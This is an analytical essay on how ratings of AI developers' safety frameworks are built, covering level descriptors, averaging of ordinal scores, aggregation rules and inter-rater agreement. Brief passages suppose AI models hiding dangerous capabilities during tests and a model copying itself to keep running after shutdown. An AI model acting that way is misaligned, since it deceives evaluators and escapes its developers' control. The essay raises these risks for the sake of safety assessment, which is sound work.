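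Another drawback of specific level descriptions is that developers can copy the wording. A company that wants to reach level 3 knows exactly which sentences to add. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

Copying a descriptor's wording isn't always bad. A developer that copies "we will halt training, internal use and release" into its framework has made a public promise, which staff and journalists can quote if the developer breaks it. The greater danger is that the developer satisfies the descriptor and does nothing else, so level 4 requires evidence that a company can't produce just by editing its framework.

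In theory, the organisation could keep the descriptors secret. Employers have tried something similar with rating forms that hide how each answer affects an employee's score, to stop managers from giving everyone high marks. Finley notes that raters tend to dislike secret scoring and sometimes get hold of the scoring key. In ratings of AI developers, secrecy would also defeat much of the purpose, because outsiders couldn't check scores against the descriptors.

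### Required levels for more capable models

A level describes a developer's policy, but whether that policy is good enough depends on how dangerous the developer's models are. A promise to halt, with no agreed details, may be sufficient while the models are harmless. The same promise could be inadequate a year later if the models have become dangerous, even though the developer would still be at level 2.

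The rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI allows for this because graders compare the developer's effort with the stakes. A specific scale can do so with a separate table that sets the minimum level for each capability threshold. An invented table for the halt policy might look like this:

| What the model can do | Required level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It gives no more help with dangerous tasks than a web search. | 1 | A halt is unlikely to be necessary yet, but the developer should have considered one. |
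| It gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. | 3 | The developer may have to stop quickly, with no time to argue about who decides. |
| It can do most of an AI researcher's work without supervision. | 4 | A much more dangerous model could follow before anyone has tested the procedure. |

A developer at level 2 would meet the requirement for the first model but not for the second. Its published result could read "level 2, with level 3 required". Readers would see what the developer has done and whether the rating organisation considers it enough.

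The table follows the logic of the paired risk and control thresholds in SaferAI's criteria. Stelling and colleagues argue that such thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer should therefore reach level 3 before it trains a model that might cross the second threshold.

A developer that sets its own thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. If the rating organisation had set the thresholds, removing them from the framework would not have changed the level xAI had to reach.

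The organisation would still have to use judgment, and critics might think the second model requires level 4. But they could dispute a number in a public table that applies to every developer, whereas with free grading the same disagreement might be hidden in one developer's C+.

The table also needs a way to show when even the highest level is not enough. Even the best policy on halting may be inadequate for a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer shut it down. The entry for such a model could be "no level on this scale is sufficient", and the developer would then have to show that it had some better protection before building the model. Without that entry, readers might take level 4 to mean that the developer was prepared for any model.

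Even a well-designed table works only if the assessor knows what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. If a model did this, the assessor would look up the required level in the wrong row and could accept a level 2 policy for a model that needed level 4.

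## Can levels be added up into one score?

A rating with 65 criteria gives each developer 65 levels. Few readers want to compare two lists of that length, so SaferAI combines the levels into a weighted average. The Future of Life Institute also averages an ordinal scale, after converting its reviewers' letter grades into numbers. Averaging treats the levels as amounts, but the written descriptions only put them in order.

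### The objection from measurement theory

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the classic account of which calculations suit which scales. Stevens was a Harvard psychologist who had helped to develop a scale of how loud sounds seem to listeners. A British scientific committee spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure sensations, took his scale as its example, and failed to agree. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and he described four types of scale:

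| Scale | Example | What the numbers show | Suitable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Which player is which | The most common value |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Which mineral is harder | The median, or middle value |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | How large a difference is | The average |
| Ratio | Length | How many times longer one object is than another | All of these, and ratios such as "twice as long" |

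His test is whether a result stays the same when one changes the numbers but keeps all the information in the scale. Switching from centimetres to inches, for example, doesn't change which group has the greater average height. On an ordinal scale, any numbers will do as long as they rise from each level to the next. Choosing different numbers doesn't change which item is in the middle, but it can change which of two groups has the higher average.

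SaferAI chose the distances between its percentages itself, so 50% is not necessarily twice as good as 25%, even though the percentages look like a ratio scale.

Stevens didn't want to ban averages of ordinal scales. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal, and that averaging them had often led to "fruitful results". He warned that such an average is wrong to the extent that the real steps between levels are unequal, so people should be careful about what they conclude from it.

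### The same levels with different numbers

SaferAI's seven levels are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Someone else could number them from 0 to 6, which would make all the steps the same size. Two invented developers, each scored on three criteria, would then change places:

| | Scores | SaferAI's average | Levels numbered 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90%, 0%, 0% | 30% | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
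| Developer B | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

Which developer should rank first depends on whether one excellent policy is worth more than three incomplete ones. The level descriptors don't specify this, so the ranking depends on the number assigned to each level.

The same reversal occurs in SaferAI's published scores. Five criteria cover how developers monitor the capabilities of their models:

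| Criterion | Weight | Meta | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers try as hard as an attacker would to bring out a model's abilities | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| The developer repeats its tests on a schedule | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| The tests allow for improvements made after training | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| Outsiders review the test methods | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | 20% | 23% |

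Naver leads only because of its schedule. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 6 and the weights stay the same, Meta leads by 1.35 to 1.25.

Breaking the totals into steps shows why. For each step between two levels, one can add up the weights of the criteria on which a developer has climbed that step:

| Step | Size in SaferAI's scale | Meta | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 10 | 60% | 25% |
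| 10 to 25% | 15 | 45% | 25% |
| 25 to 50% | 25 | 30% | 25% |
| 50 to 75% | 25 | 0% | 25% |
| 75 to 90% | 15 | 0% | 25% |
| 90 to 100% | 10 | 0% | 0% |

A developer's total is the size of each step multiplied by this share, summed over all the steps. For Meta:

10 × 60% + 15 × 45% + 25 × 30% = 20.25

Meta does better on the three lowest steps and Naver on the next two, so which company ranks higher depends on how large the low steps are compared with the high ones.

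If one developer does at least as well as another on every criterion, and better on some, no choice of numbers for the levels can reverse their order. This holds for some of SaferAI's results. For example, Meta comes first on defining a risk tolerance however the levels are spaced, because no developer scores higher on any of the three criteria and Meta's 75% for stating a tolerance in words is the best score.

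### Replies to Stevens

Many statisticians reject the rule that a scale's type determines which calculations are allowed. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) reviews almost fifty years of the debate.

In a 1953 reply, Frederic Lord imagined a professor who sells football shirts and is accused of giving first-year students unusually low numbers. The numbers only identify players, so by Stevens's rule nobody should average them. But a statistician can average them to test the accusation, because it is about the numbers themselves.

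Lord concluded that whether a calculation makes sense depends on the question. Anthropic earned 34% of SaferAI's available credit, and that figure is valid whether or not the steps are equal. But most readers probably want to know which developer manages risk better, and for that question it matters whether the steps are equal.

Louis Guttman argued that people should first decide how harmful each kind of error would be, and then choose the calculation that keeps the harm low. A company choosing an AI supplier might be content with an average. A government that fears a single catastrophic failure would be harmed most by overlooking a serious weakness, so it has a reason to count weaknesses more heavily.

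John Tukey pointed out that all knowledge rests on approximations, and that people should use results with this in mind. On this view, readers of SaferAI's ratings can take the gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% fairly seriously, but can infer very little from Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, which scored 33%.

Velleman and Wilkinson's main argument is that researchers have often averaged ordinal scales and obtained results that were scientifically meaningful and useful for decisions. This argument is convincing when someone can check the results. A university, for instance, can find out whether applicants with higher average grades do better in its exams. An organisation that rates AI developers would need similar evidence to defend its averages on these grounds.

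### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Someone who accepts SaferAI's spacing still has to choose how to combine the scores. Anthropic scores 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. OpenAI's scores, in the same order, are 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%.

SaferAI averages them. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product. Another is to use only the lowest score. To compare what the rules assume, suppose Anthropic's score for risk analysis fell from 21% to 11%. The last column gives the governance score that would make up for the loss:

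| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Governance score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.25% | 33.25% | 59% instead of 49% |
| Geometric mean | 32.4% | 33.0% | 94% instead of 49% |
| Lowest score | 21% | 28% | No score would be high enough |

Anthropic ranks first by the average, while OpenAI ranks first by the other two rules. These rankings don't depend on the discrepancies in SaferAI's paper, where the appendix gives OpenAI 25% for analysis and 39% for governance.

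With an average, a ten-point gain in one dimension always makes up for a ten-point loss in another. The geometric mean also lets a strength offset a weakness, but the lower the weak score, the more points are needed elsewhere to offset it. If the overall score is simply the lowest dimension score, nothing can offset the weakest dimension. The gate rule of a maturity model is similarly strict.

The right rule depends on how the practices work together. Risk identification, analysis and treatment are partly steps in a sequence. If a developer never notices a risk, it won't set a threshold for it or build a safeguard against it, and excellent safeguards against other risks won't help. This favours taking the lowest score. But some practices can back each other up. For example, an outside audit can catch a risk that the developer's own staff missed. Stelling and colleagues go further for a few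 criteria and count only the higher of two scores.

Using a developer's lowest score as its total also hides its other scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both score lowest on risk analysis, so the rule compares them on that dimension and ignores the other three. It would drop xAI from joint eighth place to joint last, because xAI scores only 5% for treatment. That might be a fair warning about its safeguards, but the total wouldn't show that xAI identifies risks about as well as Google DeepMind.

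The geometric mean is a compromise, but it also needs more than an ordinal scale. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who wrote that it suits only ratio scales, which have a fixed zero. If SaferAI added 50 points to every score, the averages would keep their order, but Anthropic would overtake OpenAI on the geometric mean, by 83.5 to 83.2. Applying the geometric mean directly to the 65 criteria would give every developer a total of zero, because each gets 0% on at least one criterion.

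Stevens allows the median for ordinal scales, but the median of four scores is halfway between the middle two, and finding that point requires knowing the distance between them. The median is 33.5% for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Nested criteria

The weights given to criteria can also set the distance between levels. SaferAI gives equal weight to stating a risk tolerance in words, stating it with probabilities, and stating it with numbers for both severity and probability. These criteria are nested, because a developer that meets the third also meets the second. In SaferAI's results, no developer scores higher on a more demanding criterion than on a less demanding one.

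Together, the three criteria form a ladder. The table shows the score for a developer that fully meets each criterion up to a given rung, first with SaferAI's equal weights and then with invented weights of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| The developer states its tolerance | Equal weights | 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| In words | 33% | 60% |
| In words, with probabilities | 67% | 90% |
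| With numbers for severity and probability | 100% | 100% |

Meta scores 75%, 10% and 0% on the three criteria. Its total is 28% with equal weights and would be 48% with the invented weights. The weights set the distances between levels of one subject, although they look like opinions about how important three separate subjects are.

SaferAI also gives equal weight to whether developers describe in words how secure their models must be and whether they give figures for it. G42 has the highest score for its description (90%) but gets 0% for figures, so it averages 45%. Google DeepMind scores 75% and 50%, which averages to 63%. Someone who thought such figures were mostly false precision would rank G42 first.

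Splitting the subject into separate criteria makes the scores easier to check, but readers have to work out from the weights how much more SaferAI values a risk tolerance stated in numbers than one stated in words. SaferAI could instead use a single criterion with four levels and state how many points each level is worth.

### Estimating the distances from data

A statistician can try to estimate the distances between levels from the scores instead of choosing them. The usual models come from item response theory, which explains people's answers to test questions by an ability that nobody can observe directly. The textbook chapter *Validity* applies the same idea to tests of AI systems, where people treat a score as evidence of a hidden property such as reasoning ability. For safety frameworks, the hidden property might be the overall quality of a developer's risk management, as far as the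 developer's documents reveal it.

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, from 1969, gives the probability that a developer reaches at least level *k* on a criterion:

P(level *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the developer's overall quality, and bₖ, the boundary for level *k*, is the quality at which a developer has an even chance of reaching that level. The number *a* measures how sharply the criterion separates strong developers from weak ones.

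Suppose that *a* is 1 and the boundaries for the 25%, 50% and 75% levels are −1, 0.5 and 1. A developer with a quality of 0 has a 73% chance of reaching at least the 25% level and a 38% chance of reaching at least the 50% level, so its chance of getting exactly 25% is about 35%. On this criterion, getting from the 25% boundary to the 50% boundary takes three times as much improvement as getting from the 50% boundary to the 75% boundary, but SaferAI gives 25 points for each step.

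Geoff Masters's 1982 partial credit model compares neighbouring levels. For a developer that gets either 25% or 50% on a criterion, for example, it gives the chance that the score is 50%. Each step between levels can have its own difficulty, but the model assumes that all criteria separate strong developers from weak ones equally sharply. As a result, developers scored on the same criteria always rank by the number of steps they have climbed. Developer B, with six steps, would rank above developer A, with five, however difficult each step was. Because this ranking follows from an assumption of the model, it can't prove that counting steps is the right method.

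Twelve developers are far too few to fit the graded response model well. Each criterion has six boundaries and a value of *a* to estimate, which makes 455 estimates for 65 criteria. Each developer's quality must also be estimated, bringing the total to 467, and SaferAI has only 780 scores to estimate them from.

The scores are also unevenly spread. For stating a risk tolerance in words, four developers get 10%, five get 25%, two get 50%, and only Meta gets 75%, so the boundary between 50% and 75% depends on one company. No developer gets 0%, 90% or 100%, so the scores can't be used to place the boundaries next to those levels. Where all twelve developers get 0%, as they do for giving both severity and probability in numbers, the scores can't be used to place any boundary.

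A simpler model could assume that the steps have the same relative sizes on all 65 criteria, since SaferAI uses the same seven descriptors throughout. That would reduce the number of estimates to about 80. But they would still be based on twelve developers, and the step from 50% to 75% may well be harder for cybersecurity than for staff culture. The nested criteria also clearly violate an assumption of both Samejima's and Masters's models, that among developers of equal quality, a high score on one criterion doesn't make a high score on another more likely.

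Even with more data, the estimated distances would only show how hard developers find it to reach each level. A step may be hard because it is expensive or embarrassing, even if it does little to reduce risk. There may also be no single overall quality to estimate. As *Validity* explains, one general ability and several related abilities can produce the same pattern of scores, so a model that assumes one quality can fit well even when there are several.

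### An average or a profile?

The average is the easiest rule to understand, and anyone with the scores and weights can change them and recalculate it. It also responds to small improvements. If Anthropic raised its governance score from 49% to 60%, its average would rise from 34.25% to 37%, while its lowest score would stay at 21%. An average therefore gives a company that hopes for public credit some reason to improve any of its practices, not only the weakest, as the lowest-score rule does. Stelling and colleagues also want their numbers to show whether developers are improving or getting worse over time, and a total that hardly moves would be of little use for that.

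The alternative is to publish a profile, a list of separate scores without a total. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators, investors and companies that build on AI models to use their assessments. An investor might care most about governance, while a regulator might first want to know whether a developer has identified the right risks. With a profile, each could look up the relevant score without accepting SaferAI's view of how to weight the dimensions.

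A profile of four dimension scores avoids only part of the problem, because each score is still an average of levels. A strictly ordinal profile would show how many criteria reach each level, or what share of the weight those criteria carry, as in the comparison of Meta and Naver. This is harder to read, and journalists who want a ranking would probably make up their own total. If they counted all 65 criteria equally, for example, the subject that SaferAI had divided into the most parts would have the most influence.

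A rating organisation can publish the separate scores alongside a total, and recalculate the total using a few other spacings between levels and rules for combining scores. SaferAI's readers could then see that Anthropic ranks above OpenAI only if Anthropic's strengths in risk treatment and governance can make up for its weaker risk identification and analysis.

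## Do different assessors give the same level to the same evidence?

SaferAI's researchers chose the levels used to calculate every total in the previous section. If another team read the same frameworks and chose different levels, the ranking could change even with SaferAI's weights.

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent assessors give the same score to the same evidence. If agreement is low, a developer's level depends partly on who assessed it. High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because assessors can make the same mistake. If a misleading example on an anchored scale leads them both to the same wrong level, they will agree more but be less accurate.

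### Percentages and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two assessors give the same score. This percentage can be high by chance. Suppose two assessors each mark 90 of 100 criteria as unmet and 10 as met, without reading the evidence. On average they will agree on 82 criteria, because both nearly always choose "unmet".

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

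κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two assessors' shares of cases at each level, summed over the levels. In this example it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the assessors do read the evidence and agree on 90 of the 100 criteria, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

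Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. On an ordinal scale this loses information, because 25% and 50% are much closer to each other than 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. The table compares two invented pairs of assessors who rate 60 policies as low, middle or high. Each assessor uses each level 20 times.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 36 | 36 |
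| One level apart | 24 | 0 |
| Two levels apart | 0 | 24 |
| Percentage agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Plain kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, with half credit for one level apart | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Only weighted kappa shows the difference between pair A and pair B. When the assessors in pair A disagree, their ratings are always close. Whenever those in pair B disagree, one thinks the policy is good and the other thinks it is bad, which should worry anyone who relies on their ratings.

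Someone still has to decide how much credit a near miss deserves. With three-quarters credit instead of half, weighted kappa would be 0.70 for pair A and −0.20 for pair B. Choosing the credit amounts to choosing the distance between levels, so weighted kappa has the same difficulty as SaferAI's averages. El Emam wrote in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (1998) that nobody had yet devised a completely satisfactory weighting scheme for assessments of this kind. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many other extensions of kappa.

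In a widely used table, Landis and Koch called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They conceded that these boundaries are arbitrary.

### The trials of ISO/IEC 15504

The best direct evidence on how reliably assessors rate an organisation's practices comes from the 1990s, when an international project called SPICE was testing drafts of ISO/IEC 15504, the predecessor of the standard with six capability levels. Khaled El Emam, a software researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute in Kaiserslautern, worked on a series of studies of whether assessors agreed.

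In these studies, the assessors attended the same interviews and inspected the same documents. Each assessor or team then rated the practices independently, before meeting to discuss the ratings and settle on a joint result.

El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, describe a 1996 assessment of this kind at a UK aircraft manufacturer. It covered 15 processes in the department that produced software for testing aircraft electronics. For each process, one assessor from inside the company and one from outside rated practices as not adequate, partially adequate, largely adequate or fully adequate. This produced 376 pairs of ratings.

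The two ratings were the same in about 79% of the pairs. But agreement varied enormously between processes, as these seven show:

| Process | Pairs | Same rating | Kappa, four categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing resources and schedule | 54 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning the project | 17 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Integrating and testing software | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1 |
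| Peer review | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Implementing the software design | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Maintenance | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

El Emam and colleagues set a modest standard, requiring kappa to be above 0.4 by a statistically significant margin. Nine of the fifteen processes met it. The process of integrating and testing software did not, despite 94% agreement, probably because nearly all its ratings were the same. Ratings of AI developers could easily have this problem. SaferAI gives all twelve developers 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators. If a second assessor also gave twelve zeros, agreement would be perfect but kappa would be undefined, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%.

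On three of the other failed processes, one assessor was consistently stricter than the other. For maintenance, the inside assessor, a senior manager, gave much lower ratings than the outsider. For quality assurance, the insider gave higher ratings and thought they were more accurate because he knew things that the interviewees had not mentioned. He may have been right, but an outsider could not have checked.

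Neither assessor was consistently stricter on peer review or on implementing the software design. El Emam and colleagues suggest that these processes may have been unclearly defined, that the four-point scale may have been confusing, or that the assessors may have needed more evidence.

Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, tested a later draft at the French drug company Sanofi. Two outside assessors examined 40 cases of a process being carried out, such as managing a particular project, and rated each on the five attributes up to level 3. The results are weighted kappas, so they aren't directly comparable with the plain kappas from the aircraft company:

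| Attribute | Four categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves its purpose | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Planning and monitoring | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Control of documents | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Standard process | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Skilled staff and infrastructure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The assessors also agreed fairly well on the capability levels derived from these ratings (weighted kappa = 0.70). This is reassuring because, under a gate rule, a small disagreement about one attribute can change the level of the whole process.

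However, the conditions favoured agreement. One assessor had already rated about 150 cases using the SPICE drafts, and the other about 90. Where they found the draft standard too vague, they added their own practices, including seven for delivering and installing software. Other assessors might have filled the same gaps differently. The study's funder, ELF Innovation, wanted to promote software process assessment, and Sanofi belonged to the ELF Group.

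El Emam later pooled four studies covering 19 projects in seven European organisations. Across 70 cases, the median plain kappa was 0.62, and the middle half lay between 0.44 and 0.78. He left out four cases because every rating fell in the same category, and one because an assessor was extremely biased. He calls values above 0.78 excellent only because they are in the top quarter, so the label doesn't show a government whether ratings with that much agreement are reliable enough to decide a contract.

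Some of the disagreements in the trials were mild. *Interrater Agreement in SPICE-Based Assessments* (1997) reports at least moderate agreement between two teams, and almost perfect agreement after accounting for the severity of their disagreements. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith looked separately at each practice used to determine capability and found generally high agreement, with one exception.

All these figures probably overstate how well two complete assessments would agree, because the assessors heard the same answers, including answers to questions that only one of them would have thought to ask. El Emam notes that the studies therefore tested the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments. Two teams that visited an AI developer separately might interview different people and collect different evidence.

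### Would fewer levels help?

If assessors disagree mostly because they can't tell neighbouring levels apart, merging those levels should raise kappa. Both studies tested this with the ratings they already had. To get three categories, they merged "partially" with "largely". To get two, they merged "largely" with "fully" and "partially" with "not".

At the aircraft company, reducing the scale to two categories raised kappa for seven of the 15 processes, lowered it for four, and left the four with perfect agreement unchanged. Kappa for implementing the software design rose from 0.33 to 0.68, so many of the disagreements there must have been between levels that were merged. Kappa for quality assurance fell. At Sanofi, using two categories didn't improve agreement on any attribute, and using three improved it on only one. Kappa was zero for control of documents because the ratings hardly varied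 once the categories were merged.

Graded levels are therefore not necessarily less reliable than a yes/no choice. Assessors disagreed about quality assurance even when they only had to say whether a practice was on the good or bad side of the scale. Better agreement on such a subject may require a clearer definition rather than fewer levels.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is consistent with this. Its two assessors gave the same answer on 89.4% of its yes/no indicators. If each assessor marked about 41% of the indicators as met, which was the average final score, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa about 0.78. This is as high as the top quarter of the ISO/IEC trials. But assessors only have to judge whether a company has disclosed something, and the detailed guidance for each indicator may explain the high agreement as much as the yes/no format does.

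Broad letter grades can produce much less agreement. In the first exercise in *A Process for Robust and Transparent Rating of Study Quality* (2011), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reviewers graded the overall quality of 11 medical trials, with three reviewers per trial. They gave one A, 21 Bs and 11 Cs, and disagreed on 64% of the trials. Grades assigned at random in these proportions would have differed on about 70%.

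The reviewers were all judging quality and had only three grades to choose from, yet their agreement was barely better than chance. Eleven trials are too few for a precise estimate, and medical trials differ from safety frameworks. But the A to F rubric for safety frameworks has twice as many grades and asks equally broad questions, so its designers were right to doubt that graders would apply it consistently.

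### Why SaferAI's review doesn't measure agreement

SaferAI's review and revision left few disagreements and probably improved its scores. El Emam and colleagues also recommend that assessors meet to reach a consensus, and think it reasonable to assume that joint ratings are more reliable than individual ones. But the ISO/IEC assessors recorded their own ratings first, while SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's scores. A reviewer who would have chosen 50% might accept a colleague's 25% because the reasons seemed sensible. The final agreement therefore doesn't show how often the researchers would have agreed independently, and Stelling and colleagues report no statistic for independent agreement.

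SaferAI had the same person do the initial scoring of a dimension for all twelve developers. A strict scorer would lower every developer's marks, so the ranking within a dimension may still be fair. Comparisons between dimensions are less reliable when different people score them. Governance had a different first scorer from the other three dimensions, and its peer ceiling is unusually far above its median. This may be because developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, or because the scorer was more willing to use the top of the scale.

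The effect of disagreement also depends on its direction. Suppose a second assessor's scores typically differ from SaferAI's by 15 points, with higher and lower scores equally common. If all 65 criteria had the same weight and the differences were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and a developer's total would typically change by about two points. That could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored 34% and 33%, but Cohere, at 8%, would still be far behind. If the second assessor were 15 points stricter throughout, the differences would all lower the total instead of cancelling out.

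SaferAI could test this fairly easily by asking someone who hasn't seen its scores to rate a random 100 of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, using only the frameworks and the checklists. If the new scores matched SaferAI's on 70 of them, and chance agreement was 25%, kappa would be 0.60, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.12. Unlike the ISO/IEC assessors, this person would also have to find the relevant passages, so the test would show whether another reader would reach the same scores from the documents alone.

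Several experts grade the same companies for the AI Safety Index, so the Future of Life Institute already has the data to measure how closely their grades agree. It could publish that measure without revealing who gave which grade.

### Two editions of the scores

An organisation can also test its consistency by scoring the same document twice. The Future of Life Institute hosted two tables from July 2025 that allow a rough comparison of this kind, one on risk analysis and evaluation and one on risk identification. Together they score Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on 27 criteria.

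Neither table has a named author, but the numbering, headings and weights closely match SaferAI's, so the tables are very probably an earlier edition of its scores. They also don't list the versions of the frameworks. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, which makes changes in their scores hard to interpret. The comparison is more useful for OpenAI and Meta, provided that both editions used the same versions of their frameworks:

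| Developer and subject | July 2025 | SaferAI's paper, third version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: risk tolerance in words | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI: risk thresholds in words | 90% | 50% |
| OpenAI: showing that paired thresholds keep risk below its tolerance | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI: classifying known risks | 30% | 63% |
| Meta: risk tolerance in words | 90% | 75% |
| Meta: risk modelling | 69% | 41% |
| Meta: policy on pausing | 90% | 50% |

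Risk modelling means working out step by step how a risk could lead to harm. Meta still has the highest score for it in the paper, but its lead has shrunk. In July, Meta came first among the five companies in both risk identification and risk analysis, but OpenAI does in the paper's main results.

The scores differ partly because SaferAI changed its criteria. In July, a developer had to define its risk tolerance in words for "most" risks, but in the paper it has to do so for "all" risks. A developer with a clear tolerance for three risks out of four could therefore lose marks even if neither its framework nor any assessor's judgment had changed. The July criterion on risk thresholds also used the word "most". If SaferAI tightened it in the same way, that could explain some of OpenAI's fall from 90% to 50%.

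This explanation works less well for risk modelling. In July, one of its main criteria already required models for "all the risk domains identified". Yet Anthropic's score fell from 41% to at most 29%, OpenAI's from 36% to at most 29%, and Meta's to 41%. Random disagreement would be more likely to raise some scores and lower others, so the researchers had probably become stricter about this subject or changed the criteria in other ways.

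Much of this doesn't show in the overall scores. OpenAI's total for risk identification rose from 27% to 32% because a large gain for classifying known risks outweighed its loss for risk modelling. With the July weights, the 40-point fall for risk thresholds would lower OpenAI's score for risk analysis by only about 3.5 points, and its overall score by less than one point.

The comparison doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, because the criteria changed and it isn't known whether the same people did the scoring. But it shows that comparing editions is risky, since a reader who started with the July tables would wrongly conclude that Meta's risk modelling had become much worse. SaferAI's fixed method may make scores comparable from the paper onwards.

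The July table may also explain why the paper has two scores for OpenAI's policy on pausing. The table gives 25%, as does the paper's appendix, so the team may have raised the score to 50% during its review and forgotten to update the appendix. With the lower score, OpenAI would fall behind Meta in risk analysis, so one level on one criterion determines which company leads that dimension.

### Language models as assessors

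A language model could serve as an inexpensive second assessor. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* found that model and human scores differed by one to two points on average on its five-level scale. Two assessors who picked levels at random, with equal probability, would differ by 1.6 points on average. This comparison is rough because real scores are rarely spread evenly, but a useful assessor should do clearly better than random scoring.

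A rating organisation might get better results by asking the model to answer each item on a checklist and quote the sentence it relied on, instead of asking for one overall level. For a policy on pausing, the items could include whether the developer says it "will" pause, at which threshold, and who decides. A person could then check each quotation. Fixed rules could turn the answers into a level, so the model wouldn't have to interpret "moderately addressed".

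The organisation could have the model score the same frameworks once with the overall rubric and once with the checklist, then calculate a weighted kappa between each set of scores and the human assessors' scores. The human assessors should not see the model's scores first, because those scores might influence their own. Running the model twice with the same method would show only whether its scores are consistent, because it could make the same mistake both times.

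The model shouldn't have been trained on the human scores either. SaferAI has published all its scores and reasons, so a newer model's training data may include them. If such a model gave OpenAI 50% for its risk thresholds, it might be reproducing SaferAI's score instead of assessing the framework. A fairer test would use frameworks that the human assessors had scored without yet publishing the results.

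## Does a higher level mean lower risk?

A reader who takes an AI developer's high score as a sign of low risk relies on three claims, and agreement between assessors supports only the first:

- **The score reflects the document.** Another careful reader of the same safety framework would give about the same score.
- **The document reflects practice.** The developer does what the framework promises.
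- **The practice reduces harm.** A developer that keeps these promises is less likely to cause a disaster than one that makes no such promises.

Stelling and colleagues write that raising the median developer to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody seems to have tested this assumption on AI developers, though experts have broadly endorsed many of the practices in SaferAI's criteria. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where defects are common enough to count.

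### What maturity levels predict in software

There was good reason to test maturity levels. In 1973, Nolan had published an earlier model of the stages through which a company's computing department develops. He derived the stages from the budgets of three firms, and the model soon appeared in textbooks. El Emam and Goldenson (1999) report in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* that later studies mostly failed to confirm it. The features that were supposed to mature together often didn't, and some moved in opposite directions.

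The designers of the CMM predicted that organisations at higher levels would come closer to their targets, get less variable results, and set better targets. El Emam and Goldenson reviewed the evidence up to 1999. These are four of the studies they describe:

| Sample | Source of the results | Findings at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a CMM assessment | Staff opinions | Better schedules, quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale, but no significant difference in keeping to budgets |
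| US Air Force contracts | Historical records | Costs and schedules closer to the plan |
| Fifteen projects in one organisation | Project measurements | Differences in the expected direction, but no strong evidence |
| Clients of a firm with its own seven-level model | Partly staff memories | From lowest to highest level, 350% more productivity, 90% fewer defects and 70% shorter schedules |

The most impressive figures come from a firm that studied its own clients with its own model and filled gaps in the records by asking staff what they remembered.

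In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) examined whether better quality takes extra time and work, using data on 30 products from one large IT firm. Higher CMM levels went with better quality but also with more development effort. Better quality also saved effort, and they found that these savings outweighed the extra work.

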